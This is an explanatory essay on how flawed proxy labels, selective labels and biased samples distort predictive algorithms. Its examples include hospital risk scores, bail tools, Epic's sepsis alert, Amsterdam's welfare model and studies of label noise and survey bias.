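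Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 studies of how people work with algorithms and found that 66 treated the proxy as the target, gave people no information that the model lacked, and assumed that decisions had no effect on outcomes. These assumptions are harmless when the task is estimating a number of jellybeans, but they are risky if a hospital uses the results to decide how far its doctors should rely on an algorithm's score.

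The diagram has its own limitation, which the hospital study shows. Guerdan and colleagues count the use of spending as a measurement error, as if everyone wanted to know about illness and had chosen a poor measure of it. An early summary of the study, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), argues that the bias came from the choice of label rather than from how it was measured, because hospitals and insurers have their own reasons to care about cost.

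If the staff wanted to find sick patients and chose a poor measure, a better label solves the problem. If the organization wanted to save money, spending was a good measure of its goal, and someone has to decide whether the programme should serve the budget or the patients, a disagreement that a diagram with a single Y* cannot represent.

### Hiring by height and teaching by test score

Employers used proxies long before machine learning. A US prison system set a minimum height and weight for the people it hired, because the job required strength. The Supreme Court ruled against the requirement in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). According to the playbook by Obermeyer and colleagues, the Court found that the rule discriminated against women because the prison used proxies for strength instead of testing it directly.

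Height is about as objective as a measurement can be, but a height requirement meant to select for strength could reject a strong, short woman and accept a weak, tall man. Measuring height more carefully would not have corrected either error.

The prison also had an alternative, since it could have tested applicants' strength by asking them to lift something. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes constructs that nobody can observe, such as all the crimes a person has committed, from those that someone could measure but doesn't. Strength belongs to the second group, and so, largely, does health need, which a hospital could establish by examining patients in detail. Examining every patient this way would be expensive, but a hospital could examine a few hundred and check how well its scores match the results.

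Teaching is harder to measure. Some school systems judge teachers by "value added", which compares their pupils' test scores with the scores that the pupils' earlier results would predict. If a class was expected to average 65 and averages 68, the teacher gets credit for three points. Guerdan and colleagues list three problems that arise when this measure guides the hiring of teachers:

- The test may not capture what pupils learned (measurement error).
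- The records cover only teachers whom schools chose to hire (selection bias).
- Schools also want things that the score leaves out, such as a teacher who keeps a struggling pupil from dropping out. Guerdan and colleagues call these "omitted payoffs".

They also write, though only in passing, that models with such flaws have contributed to the unwarranted firing of teachers. Unlike the prison, a school can't replace the proxy with a simple test of the real outcome, because lesson observations and pupils' opinions are proxies too.

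### Do people use worse proxies?

A defender of these algorithms could reply that every decision about scarce places needs some proxy, and that people use worse ones. A busy doctor might recommend the patients who complain most or visit most often. If so, replacing the algorithm with doctors could leave the sickest patients no better off.

The hospital study gives this reply some support. Doctors there made many of the final decisions about who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised it to 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected little or none of the bias, while a model with a better label would have corrected much more. But the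 algorithm's scores determined which patients the doctors were asked to consider, so this doesn't show how they would have chosen on their own.

In another case, the expert's judgement was the poorer proxy, and patients' own reports of pain made a better label even though they sound less objective. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. In the Commonwealth Fund interview, Obermeyer describes training a model to predict patients' reported pain from the X-ray alone. For all patients, its predictions explained pain better than the radiologists' standard grade, and the improvement was greatest for Black patients. The X-rays evidently showed something about the knee that the grade missed. Researchers had developed that grade in the 1940s and 1950s by studying English coal miners, who were all white men.

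Other evidence that people do worse than algorithms is less convincing, because researchers often score both against the proxy. Suppose a doctor has one place left and must choose between two of the insurer's members. One has five illnesses and will cost $5,000, and the other has seven and will cost $4,900. The doctor chooses the second. An algorithm that predicts spending would choose the first, and if the choices are scored by spending, the doctor's counts as a mistake. A thousand comparisons like this would show only that the algorithm is better at predicting spending. A fairness check might not help either, because, as *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out, a model can pass one while predicting the wrong quantity.

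Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the "Oracle Test", in which you imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry you. For the jellybeans, probably nothing would. For the care programme, you would still worry that some sick patients have low healthcare costs. A hospital can ask this question before it buys anything, and the answer doesn't depend on whether its doctors are good judges.

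The reply is still right that a flawed proxy should be compared with the realistic alternatives. One advantage of an algorithm is that its target is written down. The researchers could see that the target was costs, replace it and measure the result, which is much harder to do with a doctor's habits. But a doctor's habits affect only that doctor's patients, while health systems and insurers in the United States apply algorithms of this kind to roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

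## What goes wrong when past decisions shape the record?

In the hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues, every patient had a spending figure, but many outcomes are recorded for only some people. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if a judge releases the defendant. Earlier decisions can also change an outcome, as when treatment prevents a death. They can also determine who gets a record, as when police patrol one district more than another.

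### Selective labels

The bank's and the court's records both have selective labels, one of the five sources of bias that Guerdan and colleagues list. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail as its main example. A judge might see 200 defendants who look alike on paper, with the same age, charge and number of earlier arrests, and release half of them.

| | Defendants | Would reoffend if released | Rate | On record? |
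|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 100 | 20 | 20% | Yes |
| Held | 100 | 60 | 60% | No |
| All | 200 | 80 | 40% | |

A model trained on the court's records learns that people like this reoffend 20% of the time, but the true rate is 40%. Testing the model won't expose the mistake, because the test set also contains only released defendants, and 20% of them did reoffend. If the court trusted the model and released all 200, 80 would reoffend instead of the 40 it expected.

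The records are misleading because the judge noticed something that nobody wrote down, such as a threat muttered in the courtroom. If the judge had decided by tossing a coin, the records would have been accurate, since about 40% of each half would have reoffended. The records understate the danger more when the judge is better at spotting it.

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving extra weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. That can't help here, because the released and held defendants look identical in the records. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that such corrections often fail even if the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. For example, if judges hold everyone charged with murder, the data contain no released murder defendants to weight.

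Missing outcomes also limit fairness checks. A bank can compare how often its borrowers from different groups repay, but it can't count the rejected applicants who would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows mathematically that simple ways of handling the missing outcomes do not guarantee fair decisions.

A bank knows which outcomes it is missing. Hospital data can be worse, because a patient who was never tested may be recorded as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study what happens when this error is more common in some groups than in others. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 patients, and 100 people in each group have a disease. If doctors test a random 80% of one group and 50% of the other, they will find about 80 cases in the first and 50 in the second. A model trained on these labels will learn that the less-tested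 group is healthier.

### Borrowing outcomes from a lenient judge

Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but differences between judges provide indirect evidence. Cases often go to whichever judge is on duty, so judges see similar mixes of defendants, yet some release more of them than others. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used these differences to test whether an algorithm could choose whom to release better than judges do.

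Suppose Judge A and Judge B each see 100 similar defendants. Judge A releases 90 and Judge B releases 80, of whom 16 reoffend. The researchers use an algorithm to rank Judge A's 90 released defendants by risk and, on paper, jail the 10 ranked riskiest. That leaves 80 people free, as many as Judge B released. If only 12 of those 80 reoffended, the algorithm has done better than Judge B at the same release rate. The researchers know the outcomes for all 80 because Judge A actually released them.

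Strictly speaking, this method compares Judge B with a combination of Judge A and the algorithm, because Judge A chose the first 10 people to jail. It also depends on the judges having similar caseloads. Researchers can use it to estimate the effect of jailing more of Judge A's defendants, but not what the 10 whom Judge A jailed would have done if released.

In a simulation based on New York City bail decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could cut crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42% fewer people without increasing crime. The published version, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), reports that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that racial disparities could shrink at the same time. The researchers found similar results in national data.

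### When treatment hides the danger

A correctly recorded outcome can also mislead. If a nurse keeps a frail patient out of hospital, the record shows no admission, which can make the patient look low-risk.

Suppose 100 patients arrive at a hospital with alarming symptoms. Without prompt treatment 30 would die, but the doctors recognize the danger and treat them at once, and only 5 die. Another 100 have milder symptoms, so the doctors don't hurry, and 8 die. A model trained on these deaths will rank the patients with alarming symptoms as the safer group.

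This is a correct forecast of what happens under the usual care. It becomes dangerous if the hospital uses the scores to decide whom to treat first, because the low death rate depends on the treatment that the scores would then delay.

When people act on a model's predictions, they change the data later used to judge the model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* therefore treats a new prediction tool as a policy change and recommends measuring its effects on decisions and outcomes as well as its accuracy.

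### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which sells the electronic records software that many American hospitals use, designed the Epic Sepsis Model to warn doctors before sepsis set in. The model gave every patient a new risk score every 20 minutes.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, checked sepsis prediction scores from 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They first counted every score up to discharge, then only those from before the patient met the official criteria for sepsis, and finally only those from before doctors had ordered any test or treatment that suggested they suspected sepsis.

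| Scores counted | ROC AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who got sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before doctors acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, the model did no better than guessing. Its flags were right 5% of the time (last row), about the same as if it had flagged patients at random.

The sepsis model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors prescribe when they suspect an infection. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. A model could therefore score well by relying on signs that a doctor was already worried. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the model as possibly "cribbing doctors' suspicions".

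Some of the drop also occurred because less information is available early in a stay. To estimate how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used data such as vital signs. Its ROC AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Early treatment may also have made the alert look worse than it was. If doctors treat an infection so promptly that the patient never meets the criteria for sepsis, a justified warning counts as a false alarm.

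Other hospitals had better results, but not consistently. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the original model. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that in two county emergency departments in 2023, the alert gave doctors a median warning of 0 minutes.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital system can train on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version did much better, with a ROC AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its range was barely lower, at 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only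 scores from before doctors acted. When the model correctly flagged a patient, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the site.

False alarms remain common. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organizations were still using the original version, while 95 were using the new one.

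The label still depends on what doctors do. Wong and colleagues' definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and gave antibiotics. If nobody suspected sepsis, the patient is recorded as not having it, and a model that caught the case would be marked wrong. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that the definition requires, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

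In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) hid the model's scores from doctors so that the scores could not influence their decisions. They ran the new version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. The ROC AUC was 0.89, and it stayed as high when they dropped all scores from after doctors had ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. The new version's accuracy therefore still depends partly on scores made after a doctor has started to worry, but its earlier scores are much better than chance.

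Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the ROC AUC from 0.85 to 0.94.

### Arrests as a record of crime

Police work shapes the crime record even more than doctors' orders shape the sepsis record. A court that wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime usually has to rely on whether police arrest the defendant again. Rearrest records miss crimes nobody detects and include people arrested for things they didn't do.

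Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, 100 of whom commit a drug offence in a given year. Police patrol one heavily and arrest 30 of its offenders, but arrest only 10 in the other. In the arrest records, offending appears three times as common in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood. If the police use those records to plan next year's patrols, they will keep patrolling that neighbourhood more heavily and finding more crime there.

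Earlier arrests are also a standard input for tools that predict rearrest, so the same patrols can affect both the prediction and the label used to check it. A tool could score well partly by predicting where the police will be.

This problem is part of a long argument about COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Critics replied that such a comparison must account for each group's reoffending rate, and that Black defendants had more prior arrests, which help predict reoffending.

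Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, object that this reply assumes arrests accurately reflect crime. They point out that reliable figures exist for who gets arrested but not for who commits crimes. Their analysis found racial bias in the COMPAS data and more of it in the predictions of models trained on that data. They also reject the common view that making such a tool fairer must make it less accurate and so endanger the public. They argue that researchers measure the lost accuracy against a biased outcome.

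A lower score at predicting rearrest doesn't prove that a tool has become better or worse at predicting crime. Without a trustworthy record of offending, it is hard to show how large the bias is. The bias is also likely to vary with the offence, because police find drug possession mostly by looking for it, whereas victims report many robberies wherever they happen.

A missed court date is a better label than an arrest because the court records who failed to appear, and that record doesn't depend on where police patrol. It is still a selective label, since a defendant in jail has no chance to miss the date. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judges' decisions, describes failure to appear and subsequent offending as comparatively clear benchmarks. That is fair for failure to appear, but it overstates how clear subsequent offending is when the evidence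 for it is an arrest.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to deal with these problems before deploying a model. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to flag welfare applications likely to contain errors. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project with the city's cooperation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures.

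Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped a model could take over the screening, send fewer people to the investigators and find more real errors.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Its inputs were 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims, but not gender, nationality or age. Each label recorded whether a case had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with some groups, the labels would contain the same bias.

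The labels were also selective, because the city had results only for people it had chosen to investigate. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city's choices made errors look far more common than they probably were, whereas the court's choices in the bail case made a group look safer than it was.

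The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organizations rarely do, and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

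To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those without one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. But the labels stayed the same, and the city did not try to correct any other bias.

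Whether the original model was unfair, and to whom, depended on the measure.

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was reasonable, but every measure of wrongful flagging in the table depends on city staff's judgment of which flags were wrong. If staff found fault more readily with migrants, they would count some wrongful flags against migrants as correct, and the model would look fairer to migrants than it was.

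The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications, this time with real investigations. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. It was now also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold set too low, which is unsurprising in a model trained mostly on cases worth investigating. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may account for some of it, since the 1,600 applications produced fairly few wrongful flags in each group.

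In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model didn't discriminate. He and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

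In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had told the city to drop the project. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Unlike the objection about bias, this one would have applied just as much to a model trained on perfect labels.

### Compared with unaided decisions

When the pilot ended, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". A tool trained on bad records, like one trained on a flawed proxy, should be compared with the people it would replace, who may do no better.

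The research on judges supports this defence. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that judges were responding to "noise" as if it were useful information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a defendant's demeanour and a judge's fatigue as examples of such noise. A judge sees things that the records leave out, but this is an advantage only if those things help predict what the defendant will do.

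Selective labels do more harm when judges use unrecorded information well, which is why the records in the bail case were badly wrong. Courts with such judges also have the least to gain from an algorithm. Judges who respond mostly to noise leave records closer to the truth, and their decisions are the easiest for an algorithm to improve on.

Kleinberg and colleagues' gains came from a simulation in which the algorithm's choices took effect. In practice, a judge decides and often overrides the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that comparisons of algorithms with people give mixed results, and that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on real decisions about bail and sentencing. They cite a review in which the ROC AUCs of six pretrial tools ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, which is better than guessing but still means many mistakes. Jail populations have fallen in some places after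 courts adopted such a tool, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* warns that it is hard to separate the tool's effect from that of other reforms.

The evidence is easier to interpret when everyone's outcome is recorded, regardless of earlier decisions. A university knows which of its students graduated, including those who got no extra help. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising scheme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points, though some of that gain may have come from the advisers' attention rather than the predictions. Wisconsin schools used a system that predicted which pupils would drop out, and an observational study found that it had little or no effect on their success.

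## Does more data cure bad labels?

Developers who doubt their labels often collect more of them, since checking 1,000 by hand is slow and downloading another million may take an afternoon. Whether this helps depends mainly on whether the errors are random or systematic, meaning they lean in one direction. More data can overcome a surprising amount of random error, but it leaves systematic error in place and makes the wrong answer look more certain.

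### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a faulty program flips a random 30% of the labels in a huge archive of chest X-rays. Take 1,000 X-rays that share a certain pattern of shadows, where 900 of the patients have pneumonia. About 630 of those 900 keep the label "pneumonia", and about 30 of the other 100 wrongly receive it. About 660 of the 1,000 labels are therefore "pneumonia", which is still a clear majority. A model that learns the more common label will answer "pneumonia" for this pattern and be correct for 90% of the patients, although only 70% of its training labels are correct.

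This works for any pattern. If *p* is the true rate of pneumonia and *η* (eta) is the share of labels flipped, then

observed rate − 1/2 = (1 − 2*η*) × (*p* − 1/2)

As long as *η* is below one half, the first bracket is positive, so random flips move the observed rate closer to 50% than the true rate but keep it on the same side. With enough data, a model can therefore learn the same answers it would have learned from perfect labels.

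Rates close to 50% take more data to tell apart. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, give the standard result that if each label is flipped at random with probability *η*, *D* labels are worth about *D*(1 − 2*η*)² clean ones.

| Labels flipped at random | Clean labels that 1 million are worth |
|---|---|
| 10% | 640,000 |
| 30% | 160,000 |
| 45% | 10,000 |
| 49% | 400 |

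Bad labels can still be good value. For the same price, a million labels with 30% flipped at random are worth more than 100,000 perfect ones.

Subramanyam and colleagues apply the same idea to language models through a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. The error is called the loss, and for a language model it measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Their version is

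loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(*D*^β × *Q*^γ) + *E*

Here *N* is the model's size, *D* is the amount of data, and *Q* is the data's quality, on a scale from just above 0 to 1. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. Researchers estimate the other letters from experiments. When Subramanyam and colleagues deliberately corrupted the training data for translation and text-prediction models, the loss rose predictably as quality fell, and moderate corruption did little harm.

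In this formula, quality only multiplies quantity, so enough extra data can make up for any loss of quality. That is reasonable for random corruption, but anyone who applies the formula to other kinds of error has assumed, before any experiment, that more data will fix them.

### A hundred random labels for every correct one

The best-known demonstration of this robustness is *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). Rolnick, Veit and colleagues took correctly labelled images, added many more with random labels, and tested the trained networks on clean labels.

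| Dataset | Random labels per correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet (photographs in many categories) | 5 | 70%, counting any of the model's top five guesses |

About 11% of the labels in the MNIST experiment were correct, compared with the 10% that random guessing would have produced. This was enough because the correct label only has to be more common than each of the nine wrong ones.

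A network learns by averaging the corrections from a batch of images and adjusting its internal numbers. The corrections from random labels point in all directions and mostly cancel out, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches made the networks more robust to random labels, as this explanation predicts.

The networks needed a lot of data, though. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels (22,000 labels in total) to reach 90% accuracy on the digits with 10 random labels per correct one. With 50 random labels per correct one, they needed about 10,000 correct labels (510,000 in total).

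They also tried errors concentrated on particular wrong answers, such as labelling many 4s as "9". With 20 noisy labels for every correct one, accuracy stayed high until the most frequent wrong label was almost as common as the right one.

More recent work on medical images had a similar result for random errors. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, trained a model to find breast cancer in small images of lymph-node tissue. They gave it 50,000 labels, 27.2% of them randomly wrong, plus another 10 to 1,000 that were all correct. The model's ROC AUC was 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

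In all these experiments, the researchers picked at random which images to mislabel. In the experiment by Rolnick and colleagues, a 4 could be more likely to be labeled "9" than "7", but a badly written 4 was no more likely to be mislabeled than a neat one. But human annotators misread the 4s that look like 9s, and a second annotator will probably misread the same ones.

### What a larger sample settles on

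Many records also miss positives far more often than they invent them. Let *a* be the chance that a true negative gets a positive label, and *b* the chance that a true positive gets a negative label. The positive labels then come from two sources: true positives that escaped an error, which make up (1 − *b*) × true rate, and true negatives that suffered one, which make up *a* × (1 − true rate). Added together, they give

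observed rate = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × true rate

Random flipping is the special case in which *a* and *b* are equal.

Suppose a clinic offers treatment to any group of patients with at least a 50% rate of some illness. In one group the true rate is 70%, but doctors record only 60% of the cases, perhaps because these patients find it hard to get an appointment. The doctors never record the illness in a healthy person. So *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.4, and the observed rate is

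0 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.42

The group falls below the threshold and gets no treatment. With records for only 100 patients, there is about a 1 in 15 chance that the observed rate will reach 50% by luck and the clinic will make the right decision. With 10,000 patients, that chance is almost zero, because the extra records bring the estimate closer to 42% rather than 70%.

The clinic couldn't detect the problem from the records alone, because they would look the same if 42% of the group were ill and doctors had found every case. But if it examined a few hundred patients thoroughly and found that *b* is 0.4, it could reverse the formula and get 0.42/0.6 = 70%.

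As in the insurer's case, an error that affects everyone equally doesn't change a ranking, provided that *a* and *b* add up to less than 1. But if doctors record every case in a second group whose true rate is 50%, that group will rank above the one with 70%.

### The same error rate with different errors

Xu and colleagues tested how much the pattern of errors matters by repeating the cancer experiment with labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text. BiomedCLIP mislabeled 27.2% of the images, the same share as in the random version, but the model trained on its labels had a ROC AUC of only 0.84 to 0.85, about 0.1 lower. BiomedCLIP makes the same mistake on images that look alike, so the trained model learned those mistakes.

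Xu and colleagues also varied the number of correct labels and the number from BiomedCLIP.

| Correct labels | ROC AUC without BiomedCLIP | With 1,000 of its labels | With 50,000 of its labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

A developer with only 10 correct labels should add as many BiomedCLIP labels as possible, but for one with 5,000, each increase in the number of BiomedCLIP labels makes the model worse. BiomedCLIP's own ROC AUC on this task is about 0.84, and adding 50,000 of its labels moves every model's score most or all of the way to that level. Using a bigger model doesn't prevent this. Xu and colleagues tried six models, the largest with 11 times as many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) as the smallest, and all of them levelled off between 0.84 and 0.87.

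The researchers turned this into a rule that machine-made labels are worth adding only if a model trained on the correct labels alone does worse than the machine that made the labels on a small set of checked cases. The rule was right in 39 of 42 comparisons.

But systematic errors are not always worse than random ones. On a set of chest X-rays with 15 categories, BiomedCLIP's labels gave a ROC AUC of about 0.62, while random errors at the same rate gave 0.58 to 0.60. Most of the diseases in this set are rare. If 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease, flipping 28.3% of the labels at random leaves about 14 correct positives and 277 false ones, and the 5,000 noisy labels in this test were too few to average out those errors. BiomedCLIP had only sorted the X-rays into normal and abnormal, but this was useful information for most diseases.

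The hint was harmful for the category "No Finding", which means a healthy X-ray. A model trained on 50 correct labels and 50,000 from BiomedCLIP had a ROC AUC of 0.28 on this category, much worse than guessing. This is probably because the researchers gave all 15 categories the same "abnormal" score, so the sicker a patient looked, the more strongly the labels indicated a healthy X-ray.

### A large sample of the wrong people

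More data can also fail when every label is correct, if the wrong people are in the dataset. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the gap between a sample's average and the population's:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

The first term, *ρ* (rho), is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. It is zero if people with different answers are equally likely to take part. *f* is the share of the population in the sample, and the last term, *σ* (sigma), measures how much people's answers vary.

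Even a tiny correlation can do great harm. From a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated that *ρ* was about −0.005 for Donald Trump's voters, meaning that they were very slightly less likely to report their choice. Suppose a survey with this flaw reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. In a close race *σ* is about 0.5, so the error is

−0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

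The survey would put Trump's share about 2.5 percentage points too low. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million people, which assumes a random sample, is only 0.06 points. A random sample of about 400 people would have been just as accurate, and everyone would have seen from its wide margin of error not to trust it too far. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

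In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
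| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a week | 4 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's margin of error was too small to see on a chart. The researchers calculated that its April 2021 estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

The surveys differed in how they recruited people. Delphi–Facebook recruited active Facebook users and did not adjust for education or race, so it underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. Ipsos recruited by post and gave tablets and internet access to people who had no internet at home. Adjusting the results afterwards is not always enough, since the Census survey adjusted for education and race and was still badly wrong.

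*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey of about 25,000 people had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a survey of about 2,700. The smaller survey was again more accurate, but its error was still large, so a small sample isn't necessarily a good one.

A published reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objects that Meng's method leaves out errors unrelated to sampling and can't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The first point is fair, because if some people falsely said they had been vaccinated, the calculation would treat the resulting error as a sampling problem. On trends, the large surveys have a mixed record. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it got the national trend wrong too, but by May it ranked the states by vaccination rate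 fairly well.

Meng's formula covers errors caused by who is in the sample, not by wrong labels. Meng states that it applies only when the recorded answers can be trusted. If a survey reaches the whole population, *f* is 1 and the formula gives an error of zero. But the clinic could include every patient in the country and still get 42% for a group in which 70% are ill. A medical archive can have both an unrepresentative sample and wrong labels. Adding scans from more hospitals may make the patients more representative, but it won't correct a mistake that radiologists make everywhere.

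### When an extra fact makes predictions worse

More data can also mean more facts about each person. Developers often give a model every fact they have, expecting it to ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this can backfire when the model predicts a proxy, such as arrests instead of crimes.

Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, half the residents have an 80% chance of committing an offence in any year and the other half have a 20% chance. Police catch half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a tenth in the second. The table covers the residents who were not arrested last year.

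| No arrest last year | Heavily policed neighbourhood | Lightly policed neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Will offend next year | 44% | 49% |
| Will be arrested next year | 22% | 5% |

A clean record is better evidence of good behaviour where the police catch more offenders, so people with clean records in the heavily policed neighbourhood are slightly less likely to offend than those in the other neighbourhood. They are also more than four times as likely to be arrested. A model that predicts arrests and uses the neighbourhood as an input will therefore rate them as much more dangerous. Without that input, it will give both groups the same score, which is closer to the truth.

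Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition under which a model predicts the true outcome better without a given feature. The condition holds when, among people who are alike in every other respect the model considers, the feature goes with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. The proof covers models in which the feature raises or lowers the prediction in proportion to its value. The condition is most likely to hold when the feature has little to do with the true outcome but strongly affects the proxy, as policing affects arrests. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random error, extra features generally help, as developers expect.

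Developers can check half of this condition in their own data by seeing whether heavily policed areas have more arrests. They can't check the other half this way, because it depends on crimes that nobody recorded.

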